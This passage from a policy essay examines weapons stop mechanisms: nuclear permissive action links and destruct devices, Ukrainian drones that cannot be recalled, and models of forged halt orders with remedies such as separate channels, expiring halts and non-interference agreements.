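American officials were more willing to accept permissive action links, which act before launch. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, quotes a description of a NATO base in Germany where advisers had seen a plane standing ready with working nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. In 1962 Kennedy ordered technical controls on the about 7,000 American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands.

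The military was slow to follow. Engineers began developing permissive action links around 1961, but twenty years later about half of the American warheads in Europe still had older four-digit locks.

Minuteman needed something similar because two officers in a bunker could launch it. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), which gives the findings of a panel of scientists and officers under James Fletcher, recommended a "launch enable system" that would keep each missile disabled until an order to enable it arrived over a separate network. The panel also thought the designers could have included all its safety features when they conceived the missile two or three years earlier. A stop mechanism is usually cheaper to include at that stage, but the people paying for a new weapon tend to care more about whether it will work.

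Accounts differ on how willingly SAC accepted such controls. In *On Crimson Tide*, a letter to the Naval Submarine League, Rear Admiral Holland recalled hearing that the Air Force had installed Minuteman's links without outside pressure. The Fletcher papers are evidence against this, since they include memos on the subject from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, and the report itself came from an outside panel. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, said that SAC resisted the new rules and kept Minuteman's authorization codes at eight zeros until 1977. Others, mentioned in Anderson's chapter, say this was true of only one of the codes. If Blair was right, SAC had in effect removed a stop mechanism that presidents believed was working. That would be the closest nuclear precedent for premise 4, because the destruct device case involved only a refusal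 to add one.

An enemy can disarm a locked force by jamming the unlock code or killing the people who can send it, but it can disarm a force with destruct devices only by sending codes that the missiles accept. Blocking a message is usually easier than forging one, so one might expect an air force that feared enemy interference to have worried more about the lock.

States have good reasons to accept unlock codes but refuse destruct devices. A crew knows before launch whether the unlock code has arrived, and leaders can send it early or by several routes. With a destruct device, the crew wouldn't know whether it would stop their missile until the missile was in flight, when they could do nothing about it. An enemy who steals unlock codes can also do little with them without the weapon, but could use stolen destruct codes from a distance.

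### The navies

The strongest resistance to locks came from sailors, for reasons that had little to do with enemy forgery. In The Submarine Review in the late 1980s, Jerry Miller worried that permissive action links would make Trident missiles less reliable and so weaken deterrence. Miller also thought that critics failed to understand the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers, and noted that a more successful weapon would receive a larger share of the budget. In a letter from about 1999, Holland defended the Navy's view that an unauthorized launch was impossible because a launch already required so many people. Holland suspected that those who kept asking for more locks really wanted nuclear disarmament.

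Britain's Royal Navy also objected to permissive action links, which the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended for British nuclear weapons in 1966. Papers quoted in HarpGamer's *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a repost of a BBC report, record the Navy's reply that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. The Royal Air Force did not use the links either. Smith (2007), in a post with the same title, describes how crews armed its bombs with a small key like one for a bicycle lock until 1998. British Trident missiles still have no permissive action links, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident*.

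The British also had a strategic reason, which is a simple case of the always/never dilemma and involves no forged order. Anderson explains that under an American-style system, a submarine might be unable to fire after an attack had killed everyone entitled to send the code. Britain therefore keeps the arming material in safes on board.

Frankel discussed locks and destruct devices with retired American submarine commanders. They were "implacably opposed" to locks and uneasy about destruct devices, mainly because these would make the weapon more complicated and less reliable. If they had to choose, they preferred the destruct device, because a lock would prevent a captain from firing, while a destruct device would act only after launch and leave the captain's authority intact. SAC, by contrast, had accepted locks and refused destruct devices. Armed forces may therefore dislike a stop mechanism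 for reasons other than fear of the enemy.

The date when the US Navy finally accepted coded locks offers some support for premise 4. NTI notes that the 1992 committee believed the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. The Navy had gone without coded locks through the more dangerous decades before then, and got them within five years of that judgement. This order of events is what one would expect if states accept stop mechanisms more readily when they are less afraid of attack, although other things had also changed, including the politics of nuclear safety.

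### Ukraine's drones

Drones in Ukraine have been losing the ability to be recalled, but for a different reason. A pilot who steers a small attack drone by video loses the picture if the enemy jams the link or the drone drops behind trees. Designers have responded with last-mile navigation, which lets a drone finish the attack alone once the pilot has chosen a target. Militaries would have reason to want this anyway, because it also seems to make a hit much more likely.

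Drones can also make longer flights without a link. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in trucks. Its security service said some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. The 2026 restrictions on Starlink and Starshield probably made drones that need no link more attractive to both armies.

Many drones cannot be recalled for only a brief part of their flight. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds, so a commander who changes his mind loses about half a minute in which he could have stopped it. The Russian V2U is more worrying because it reportedly searches for its own targets and may be out of radio contact for much of its flight.

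A drone that has only lost its link, for instance to temporary jamming, would still turn back if a genuine stop order got through. If it would carry on even after receiving the order, someone has deliberately designed it not to obey, perhaps for fear of forged orders but perhaps just to save money.

Jamming alone doesn't force designers to give up recall. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot can still steer the drone away at the last moment. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

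A radio link for stop orders could also survive jamming that ruins a video link. Allen and Levin point out that GPS signals carry only about 50 bits of data a second, while video may need a million. A transmitter of the same power can put 20,000 times as much energy into each bit of the slower signal, which makes it much harder to jam. A designer could therefore leave a small receiver for stop orders in a drone that otherwise flies itself. Hills would still block the signal in places, and for a cheap drone that flies for ten minutes, many designers would reasonably decide that the receiver wasn't worth including.

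The clearest case in Ukraine of deliberately removing a stop mechanism involves Chinese hobby drones. The manufacturer's software keeps them out of restricted areas such as airports, so a false navigation signal can make a drone land by making it appear to be in one. Programmers have given soldiers altered software without these restrictions. But soldiers also wanted to fly in areas the manufacturer had closed off, so fear of false signals was at most part of the reason.

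The Ukrainian experience is thus weak evidence that states remove stop mechanisms because they fear a first strike. It is much better evidence that armies under pressure will accept weapons they can't recall. That matters in an accident or a ceasefire, whatever the designers' motives.

### When removal pays

A government that fears a forged halt has to compare two risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Blue needs its halt channel in 1 per cent of years, to stop a drone attack that has gone wrong or that nobody authorized, and that each halt prevents 10 units of loss. Suppose also that a crisis in which Red would try to exploit the channel occurs in 2 per cent of years, and that Blue loses 100 units if Red succeeds. Let *q* be the chance that Red's attempt works.

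1. The halt is worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 units a year.
2. The danger from Red costs 0.02 × 100 × *q*, or 2*q* units a year.
3. Blue does better without the halt if 2*q* is greater than 0.1, which means that *q* is above 5 per cent.

The halt is needed half as often as Red would exploit it, and it prevents a tenth of the loss that a successful exploit would cause. Multiplying a half by a tenth gives the 5 per cent. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

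| Change to the example | Removal pays if Red's chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The halt saves 100 units each time it is needed | 50% |
| A crisis comes in 10% of years | 1% |
| A successful exploit costs 1,000 units | 0.5% |
| A crisis comes in 0.1% of years | never pays |

Blue has the most reason to remove its halt if war is likely or its survival depends on these weapons. Both were true of SAC. But SAC also had a strong reason to keep a halt, since one unauthorized missile could have destroyed a city and started a nuclear war. If an unauthorized launch and a successful first strike by the adversary would be equally bad, the break-even point depends only on how often unauthorized launches and crises would occur. Suppose an unauthorized launch would happen once in 10,000 years and a crisis comes once in 50. Removing the halt is then the better choice if the exploit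 has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of working.

Frankel started from a very different estimate, writing that in hindsight the chance of an unauthorized launch during the Cold War may not have been much lower than the chance of an authorized one. If the two dangers are equally likely and equally bad, Blue should keep the halt even if the enemy's exploit is nearly certain to work. Frankel and SAC seem to have disagreed more about how often crews and machines go wrong than about cryptography. No one can settle that disagreement from the record, because no unauthorized launch of a nuclear missile is known to have happened.

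Doubt about the channel's security is another reason to remove the halt. Suppose Blue's engineers are 90 per cent sure that the channel is secure, in which case Red has a 1 per cent chance of success. They see a 10 per cent chance that Red has stolen a key, in which case its chance of success is 60 per cent. Red's overall chance is 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 60, or 6.9 per cent, which is high enough that Blue should remove the halt even though the channel is probably secure. Blue should keep the halt only if the engineers can cut the chance of a stolen key below about 7 per cent and convince the cabinet that they have.

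The calculation treats keeping and removing the halt as the only options. Blue could instead reduce *q* by improving the channel, and the United States tends to spend money on fixing weaknesses. The calculation may also understate the danger of removing the halt, because Blue may need it most often during crises, when tired crews are on alert and local commanders are frightened.

### What each side ignores

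The calculation so far counts only Blue's losses. If some of Blue's drones attack Red by mistake, most of the people killed may be Red's. Suppose that stopping such an attack saves Red 30 units and Blue 10. The halt is then worth 0.4 units a year to the two countries together, and they gain from removing it only if Red's exploit has more than a 20 per cent chance of working. Counting Red's gain from a successful exploit would raise that threshold. If the chance is between 5 and 20 per cent, Blue will remove the halt even though the two countries together would be better off keeping it.

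Red faces the same choice about its own drones. The table uses a 10 per cent chance of success for each side's exploit and shows the average yearly result, in units, compared with neither side having a halt.

| | Red keeps its halt | Red removes its halt |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps its halt | Blue +0.2, Red +0.2 | Blue −0.1, Red +0.3 |
| Blue removes its halt | Blue +0.3, Red −0.1 | Blue 0, Red 0 |

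Each side gains 0.1 by removing its halt, whatever the other does. If both do so, they end up in the bottom-right cell, where each is worse off than if both had kept their halts. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The figures leave out what each side might gain by exploiting the other's halt, but including that gain wouldn't change either side's decision about its own.

Frankel also wrote that each side would benefit if the other installed destruct devices. He hoped this would lead to cooperation, such as a joint launch of the satellites that would relay the codes. One of the five options before the 1992 study group was called "bi-national", which suggests that American officials had also considered a shared arrangement.

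Red has two reasons to want Blue to keep its halt. Red doesn't want Blue's rogue drones to hit its towns, but it may also want to use the halt one day to force Blue's whole fleet to land. If Red's foreign minister proposes that both countries fit halt channels, Blue's generals may well think first of the threat to their fleet. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Accidents Agreement, but the United States still didn't fit the device that Frankel thought the agreement implied.

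### The effect on a crisis

Removing the halt does increase stability. In the bargaining example, no deal could hold when opening halts worked 40 per cent of the time, because the gap between striking first and being struck first was 0.42 and the limit was 0.30. If both sides removed their halt channels, the gap would fall back to 0.10, which is within the limit.

A narrow range of deals becomes possible again even if only Blue removes its halt, because the gap is then 0.26. Blue can still make Red's drones land, but it is less tempted to attack because it has less to fear from waiting.

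Removing the halt works only if Red finds out. If Blue removes it secretly, Red may attack believing that Blue's drones will land, then discover that they are still flying. If Blue announces the removal, Red may suspect a bluff until it captures and examines a drone.

Being able to recall drones also protects them from ordinary bombs. Von Hippel points out that bombers can take off on warning of an attack because, unlike missiles, they can come back if the warning is false. If Blue launches its drones during an alarm and can't recall them, it may start a war by mistake, but if it leaves them parked, Red can bomb them. Suppose this vulnerability raises the first striker's chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.60 and lowers the victim's to 0.40. The gap would then be 0.20, so the two sides would lose about a third of what they had gained by removing their halts.

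Frankel made the related argument that a president who could destroy the country's own nuclear missiles in flight would have about 20 more minutes to learn whether an attack was real, which would make the threat to launch on warning more believable. Critics could answer that a president who could take the missiles back might use them to play chicken. Frankel thought Cold War history made that unlikely. But the device could encourage even a leader who isn't reckless to launch early, and the enemy might fire back before seeing the missiles destroyed. One advantage of a force without a halt is that its leaders know they can't undo an attack.

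The danger of removing halts is clearest in accidents. In the example, each side needs its halt in 1 per cent of years. If both sides remove their halts, the chance of at least one unstoppable attack over 20 years is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about one in three. Most such attacks would probably happen in quiet times and end in apologies and compensation, but one during a crisis might look like the start of a war. Blue's prime minister could truthfully tell Red that the attack was a mistake and that Blue had no way to stop it, but Red would have to decide whether to believe this while still under attack.

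### Wars that are hard to end

A war between forces that nobody can recall would also be harder to stop. This has one benefit in the bargaining model, because greater expected losses make a war less attractive to start. If the expected losses rose from 0.15 to 0.20 of the island's value for each side, the limit would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. However, this works only if leaders expect the longer war when they decide whether to attack, and a government planning to win in the first hour is unlikely to give much thought to arranging a ceasefire.

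Weapons that a government can no longer stop can endanger a ceasefire even when both sides want one. If one of Blue's drones hits a Red ship an hour into a ceasefire, Red has to decide whether Blue has cheated or has lost contact with a weapon it launched earlier. If Blue launched a few dozen drones that fly for 20 minutes, Red can wait for the last of them to come down. If the weapons can search for targets for days, Red may have to keep firing at them, and Blue may then accuse Red of breaking the ceasefire.

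Nuclear forces have a version of this problem despite their locks. In *Right of Launch*, Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) imagine a president who orders a small nuclear strike just before leaving the White House by helicopter. Fearing a loss of contact with the military, the president might also send a universal unlock code that lets commanders launch further strikes later. If the president then decides to stop, submarine and missile crews still have the code. Blair and colleagues write that changing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and that some submarines may take days or weeks to return to port for new ones.

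## Keeping a stop mechanism without rewarding attack

A government that wants to keep its halt channel can change how the halt works, switch the channel off at certain times, or get its rivals to promise not to interfere with it. Many precautions make a forged halt less likely to succeed, or less harmful when it does. They help keep the peace only if they also reduce a rival's advantage from striking first, which some sensible precautions don't do.

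### Separate groups

Blue could split its fleet across several channels instead of running it all through one. For example, it could divide 1,000 drones into five groups of 200, each with its own keys, transmitters and staff, so that Red needs a separate way into each. If Red has an independent 90 per cent chance of halting each group, its chance of halting all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. If its chance for each group is 50 per cent, its chance of halting all five is only 3 per cent. Frankel's split codes relied on similar reasoning.

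Splitting the fleet doesn't change the average number of drones Red halts, so the value of splitting depends on how many Red has to halt.

| Red's chance against each channel | Red halts an undivided fleet | Red halts all five groups | Red halts at least three of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.03% | 6% |

If one surviving group is enough to retaliate, Red has to halt all five, and splitting always helps Blue. If Red only needs to ground most of the fleet while it lands troops, splitting helps Blue when Red's access is poor but helps Red when its access is good, because Blue then gives up its one-in-ten chance of keeping the whole fleet. If each grounded drone improves Red's odds by the same amount, splitting doesn't change the advantage of going first.

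The bigger doubt is whether the groups are independent. They may have separate keys but share a radio chip, software library or maintenance contractor, or a single officer may have access to all five. Schneider warns that shared navigation systems and components such as semiconductors can create weak points across a whole arsenal. Suppose Red has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw common to every group, and otherwise has an independent 50 per cent chance of halting each one. Its chance of halting all five is then about 22 per cent, up from 3 per cent if the groups were fully independent. Ten groups would lower that only to about 20 per cent, so Blue would do better to pay for a second design than for a sixth group.

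Schneider notes that different platforms, weapons and guidance systems force an attacker to develop a separate method for each, but that they may also make the owner's forces less efficient or less safe. Variety would also make it harder for Blue to stop its own side. If each group obeys a genuine stop order 99 per cent of the time, all five obey about 95 per cent of the time, so in about one ceasefire out of 20 at least one group would carry on fighting.

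Splitting the fleet may also make Red less patient. If each way in has a 95 per cent chance of lasting the month, the chance that all five last is 77 per cent. In the earlier example with stakes of 4, Red did better by acting at once when persistence fell below about 89 per cent. Red would rarely have access to all five groups, but if it did and already stood to gain from war, it would have reason to act at once.

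### Halts that expire and weapons without one

Blue could also make the stop order less powerful. The order might make drones break off and circle at a safe distance, then lapse after 15 minutes unless headquarters renews it. If Red needs an hour to shoot down the fleet, it has to forge the first order and three renewals, and each renewal gives Blue another chance to notice and change its keys. If the first forgery works 40 per cent of the time and Blue blocks each forged renewal half the time, Red can halt the fleet for the full hour only 5 per cent of the time.

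This passes the test, because a halt too short for the attacker to exploit adds little to the advantage of striking first. But it works only if the drones do nothing irreversible during the halt, such as ditching in the sea, since they must be able to fly again when the order lapses.

How much safety an expiring halt gives up depends on what the drones do after the 15 minutes. If they resume their attack, a drone that went wrong because of a software fault may go wrong again. A ceasefire would also need 96 renewals a day, and if each got through 99.9 per cent of the time, there would be about a 9 per cent chance every day that at least one failed. If the drones fly home instead, Blue is much safer from accidents, but Red can clear the sky of drones for hours with a single forged order. An expiring halt therefore works well for pausing an attack while a government checks a warning, but poorly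 for ending a war.

Blue could also fit the halt to most of its weapons but leave it off those it needs for retaliation. Suppose each side exempts 100 of its 1,000 drones, and these limit an attacker's chance of winning after a successful halt to 75 per cent, as an outside ally did in the earlier example. An opening halt would then have to work half the time, rather than a quarter of the time, to rule out every peaceful deal. The exempt drones also have to survive bombing, so Blue should exempt the weapons that are hardest to find.

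Bugos (2023), in the Arms Control Association report *Arms Control Tomorrow*, suggests something similar for nuclear command. The United States could build a small core system that supports only basic retaliation. It could also keep the old command system running alongside the new one until the new one has a strong record of doing the same job.

In the earlier example, if both sides removed every halt, there was about a one-in-three chance of at least one unstoppable attack over 20 years. If the risk is proportional to the number of weapons without a halt, exempting only a tenth of them from the halt requirement cuts that chance to about 4 per cent. However, governments tend to keep their most destructive weapons for retaliation, so the accidents would be fewer but might be much worse. Blue could reduce the danger by keeping the exempt weapons locked in their launchers until an attack had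 begun, since a drone that isn't on patrol can't go astray. But Red could then try to jam the unlock order.

### Switching the halt off as war approaches

Blue could keep the halt in peacetime, when accidents are its main worry, and switch it off when war looks likely. That is somewhat earlier than Frankel proposed for nuclear missiles. Once the halt is off, a forged halt order from Red would have no effect. Switching it off is dangerous for much the same reasons that mobilising an army was dangerous in 1914.

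Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914. Its ministers could see this as a precaution, because their army took a long time to assemble. But Germany's war plan depended on beating France before that army was ready. On 31 July Germany demanded that Russia stop within 12 hours, and the next day it declared war. Mobilisation had made Russia look as if it was preparing to attack, and had also limited the time Germany had to beat France.

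Switching off a halt could do both. If Blue were planning to attack, it would certainly switch off its halt first, so that Red couldn't respond in kind. A peaceful but frightened Blue might also switch off its halt. Suppose Red thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Blue is planning an attack, and that a peaceful Blue would switch off its halt in one crisis out of four. When Red learns that Blue is switching off its halt, it should raise its estimate of the chance that Blue is planning an attack to about 17 per cent.

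In the bargaining example with halts that work one time in five, Red does better to attack if its suspicion is above about 7 per cent, assuming it can still forge a halt. Once Blue has switched off its channel, Red has lost its best opening move and does better to attack only if its suspicion is above about 36 per cent. At a suspicion of 17 per cent, Red therefore does better to attack while Blue is switching off the channel, but not afterwards.

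The speed of the switch therefore matters a great deal. Red has almost no time to react if the whole fleet can change over in seconds, but may have days if each drone has to return to base first.

Switching off a halt is worse than mobilisation as a signal of resolve. Patell and Guest, drawing on Fearon's work, use mobilisation as an example of a costly signal. Because it is expensive, it shows that a government cares about the dispute, and it also puts that government in a better position to fight. Switching off a halt costs very little, so Red learns little about Blue's resolve but still faces a fleet it can no longer stop.

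Blue could try to switch off the halt secretly in a crisis. But a Red government that has already broken into the channel may well notice, and it would be the one most able to exploit the delay. A Red government without access might not notice, and might attack later because it mistakenly expected to find a way in. Blue could instead switch off the halt at irregular times in quiet years, so that doing so in a crisis would look less unusual. It could also help to exchange schedules and broad plans for cyber exercises, as Bugos recommends for nuclear states. But Blue would have no protection against accidents during each rehearsal.

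If a radio order can switch the halt back on, Red can try to forge that order too. If only a technician can do it, drones already in the air cannot be halted until they land, even if the two governments settle their dispute in the meantime.

Acton thinks nuclear states could make a similar choice about permissive action links. They might accept a greater risk of unauthorized use and remove these locks, for fear that hackers could use them to block a genuine launch. They might also disperse mobile missiles or issue nuclear threats. Acton warns that dispersal and threats could make nuclear use more likely later in the crisis, even if the state only wanted to protect its forces.

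### Promises not to interfere

Red could also promise to leave Blue's halt channel alone. Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy under President Clinton, proposed a promise of this kind for nuclear forces in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014). He wanted the United States, Russia and China to rule out cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command and control (Marks, *CNAS: Make cyber deals with Russia, China*, 2014). Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) explains that his chief concern was that cyber meddling might weaken mutual deterrence between the United States and Russia. The article also describes a later proposal by a writer named Malcolmson, under which the three countries might eventually share intelligence about others trying to steal or disable nuclear technology.

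Experts have since tried to prepare for official talks. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) gathers unclassified material that American and Chinese officials could use to discuss cyber threats to nuclear command. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) grew out of an unofficial dialogue between American and Russian experts that ended in 2021. It recommends that both governments stay out of each other's nuclear weapons, command networks and warning systems, and not help anyone else who breaks in. Either government could begin with its own pledge, without a treaty.

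NTI's proposal also covers spying, which is hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack. An attacker would almost certainly have to penetrate missile systems in advance to disable them by cyber means, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*. A ban on attacks alone would therefore allow Red to do almost all the preparation. Acton points out that even if Blue's engineers could prove that a piece of malware only collected data, Red might be able to use the same entry point for an attack until Blue found and closed it.

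It is unclear how much states would lose by giving up this spying. NTI thinks the information would have limited value and would rarely be decisive. Acton thinks the information may be impossible to get any other way. He also notes that a government may want it for defensive reasons, such as checking that a rival isn't preparing to use nuclear weapons. If Acton is right, a ban would remove one source of reassurance in a crisis and give both sides a strong motive to cheat.

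A promise could reduce the advantage of going first if Red keeps it in peacetime, though it is unlikely to restrain a government that has already decided to start a war. Red would enter the crisis without the access it needs, and could hardly build that access in a few days. Compliance does not have to be perfect. In the earlier example, Blue was better off removing its halt if Red had more than a 5 per cent chance of exploiting it. A promise that cut Red's chance from 10 to 4 per cent would be enough for Blue to keep the halt, if Blue believed the promise.

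The hard part is trusting the other side to comply, since verification, as NTI accepts, may be impossible. Acton thinks deterrence could replace verification. Each side would keep searching its own networks, so any state tempted to cheat would have to expect the victim to find the intrusion and respond in kind. The 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage offers some precedent. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency reported that Chinese cyber activity was lower than before the agreement and was aimed mostly at defence contractors and technology and communications firms.

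But responding in kind could be risky with halt channels. In the bargaining example, the gap between striking first and being struck first was 0.26 when only Red could open with a forged halt, and 0.42 when both could, so Blue would make the problem worse if it answered Red's cheating by breaking into Red's channel. Blue should probably threaten some other penalty, such as sanctions. The intruder might also be an outsider, and the agreement could then make the discovery more alarming, because Blue would think Red had broken its word.

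Any agreement also has to define which systems are off limits, which is difficult for nuclear command because many radars and satellites also serve conventional forces. A halt channel that carried only stop orders would be easier to define. Red would also have a reason to protect it, since the halt might stop a stray Blue drone from hitting a Red town. But all these proposals concern nuclear systems, and armed forces may be much less willing in wartime to spare a network that controls ordinary drones.

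A unilateral pledge can spread. Bugos gives the example of the American commitment in April 2022 not to test missiles that destroy satellites. Seven more countries made the same commitment within months, and more than 150 voted for a UN resolution supporting it. Anyone with a good radar can see the debris from such a test, but an intrusion into a halt channel may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

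Some other proposals need less trust. NTI proposes that the officials who can order the use of nuclear weapons approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's deterrent. Acton would have the president decide, after being offered at least one alternative that doesn't affect nuclear systems. A similar rule for halt channels would force Red's leaders to consider the risks before their engineers broke in, instead of first hearing about the forged halt in a crisis.

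Official agreements have been narrower. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but this didn't commit them to leave each other's networks alone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which would create a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Such an agreement might help Blue explain a stray drone, but it wouldn't protect a halt channel.

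Political conditions for a new agreement are poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. That year's review conference for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without consensus. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, still thinks there might be more room for agreement where AI meets nuclear weapons than elsewhere in either field. It is starting a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might accept.

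### Weapons that cannot strike first

A promise can also fail because a government changes its mind. Patell and Guest point out that new officials may have different goals from their predecessors, and that the same officials may become more aggressive as their country grows stronger. Patell and Guest therefore consider building limits into the weapons, which in the island case would reassure Red that Blue won't strike first.

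Active shields fire only in response to an attack, so Blue could use them to defend itself but not to start a war. In the bargaining example, suppose that all of Blue's drones are active shields and that Blue has a 25 per cent chance of winning if it attacks without them. It still has a 45 per cent chance if Red attacks first. Blue is now better off waiting than attacking, so Red has little to fear from waiting too.

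Patell and Guest set three conditions:

1. Red has to be confident that the weapons really are active shields. It needs some way to check that Blue hasn't tampered with them and isn't secretly building replacements without the limits.
2. The shields have to make up a large enough part of Blue's arsenal. Otherwise Blue could attack with everything else.
3. Neither side can easily deceive them. Blue might fake a Red attack to unlock its own weapons, while Red might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

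The third condition also makes the rules hard to negotiate, because each government will favour a trigger that it secretly knows how to fool.

Suppose Red can keep the shields locked during its opening attack 40 per cent of the time. Red's chance of winning if it strikes first rises to 71 per cent, and it won't accept less than 56 per cent of the island. Blue gains so little from attacking that it would accept just 10 per cent. That leaves many possible peaceful deals, but all of them give Red more than half. The shields make war less likely even when Red can sometimes keep them locked, but Blue loses bargaining power.

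Blue could also exploit a loophole by starting a war with a few ordinary missiles and letting Red's reply unlock the shields. To prevent this, the designers would need a system that could distinguish an attack from a justified response, and governments often disagree about which is which.

Patell and Guest think a simpler limit might be easier to agree on and harder to fool. For example, a missile could disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace, which would only require it to determine its position. Blue's drones could then defend the island but not bomb Red's ports. The limit could still fail if Red fed the drones a false position.

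Automatic degradation works the other way round, locking or breaking important Blue assets if there is credible evidence that Blue has carried out a first strike. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres. They compare this to the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which UN sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

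Red could exploit this by faking evidence of a Blue first strike and then attacking while Blue's assets were locked. This would have much the same effect as forging a halt order. The risk is greater if the trigger relies on physical sensors rather than authenticated messages.

The mechanism can still make a first strike less attractive. Suppose both sides install it, and an attacker can trick the other side's mechanism into locking its drones 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a side has a 5 per cent chance of winning if only its drones are locked, and an even chance if both fleets are locked. A side's chance of winning would then be 0.26 higher if it struck first than if it were struck first. If each mechanism also detects a real first strike by its own side 20 per cent of the time and immediately locks that side's drones, the gap falls to about 0.06, less than the 0.10 gap when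 nobody could lock or halt anything.

This result depends on the attacker's drones locking before they complete the opening strike. If the evidence takes an hour to confirm and the strike takes 20 minutes, the gap stays close to 0.26. A faster trigger leaves less time to rule out a mistake. Blue could lock its assets only for a limited period, which would make a false alarm less harmful but also weaken the threatened punishment. It could let officials cancel the lock, but then an aggressive government might cancel it after a real first strike.

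Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today. They also argue that an imperfect limit can still be useful. If a defensive attack would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail, a rival has less reason to fear a first strike.

### Where the remedies conflict

Some of these measures undermine each other. Separate groups are safest when they use different designs, but Red can check a limit more easily if every drone has the same design. By inspecting the drones, Red would also learn how their software works, which might help it forge a halt. A non-interference agreement is meant to keep Red out of the systems that active shields might require it to examine.

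The weapons that Blue exempts for retaliation cause a similar problem. Blue wants them to work whatever Red does, but Red would most like to see limits on the weapons it cannot stop. Red may accept a few exempt weapons as insurance, but if Blue exempts half its fleet, active shields on the other half will not reassure Red.

A wartime switch is even harder to combine with active shields or automatic degradation. If Blue can turn the limits off in a crisis, Red can't rely on them when it is most afraid. If Blue can't turn them off, it has to fight with a mechanism that Red has spent years studying.

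Separate groups and expiring halts fit together much better. Red would have to break into several channels and keep renewing its forged orders in each, and Blue wouldn't need to switch anything off as a crisis grew. If Blue also kept a small, well-hidden retaliatory force outside the halt system, it could protect itself without Red's cooperation. It would still have to pay for several designs and accept that some of its weapons might not stop when ordered. These measures also wouldn't reassure Red about a Blue first strike, because they would protect Blue's fleet from a reply in kind if Blue attacked.
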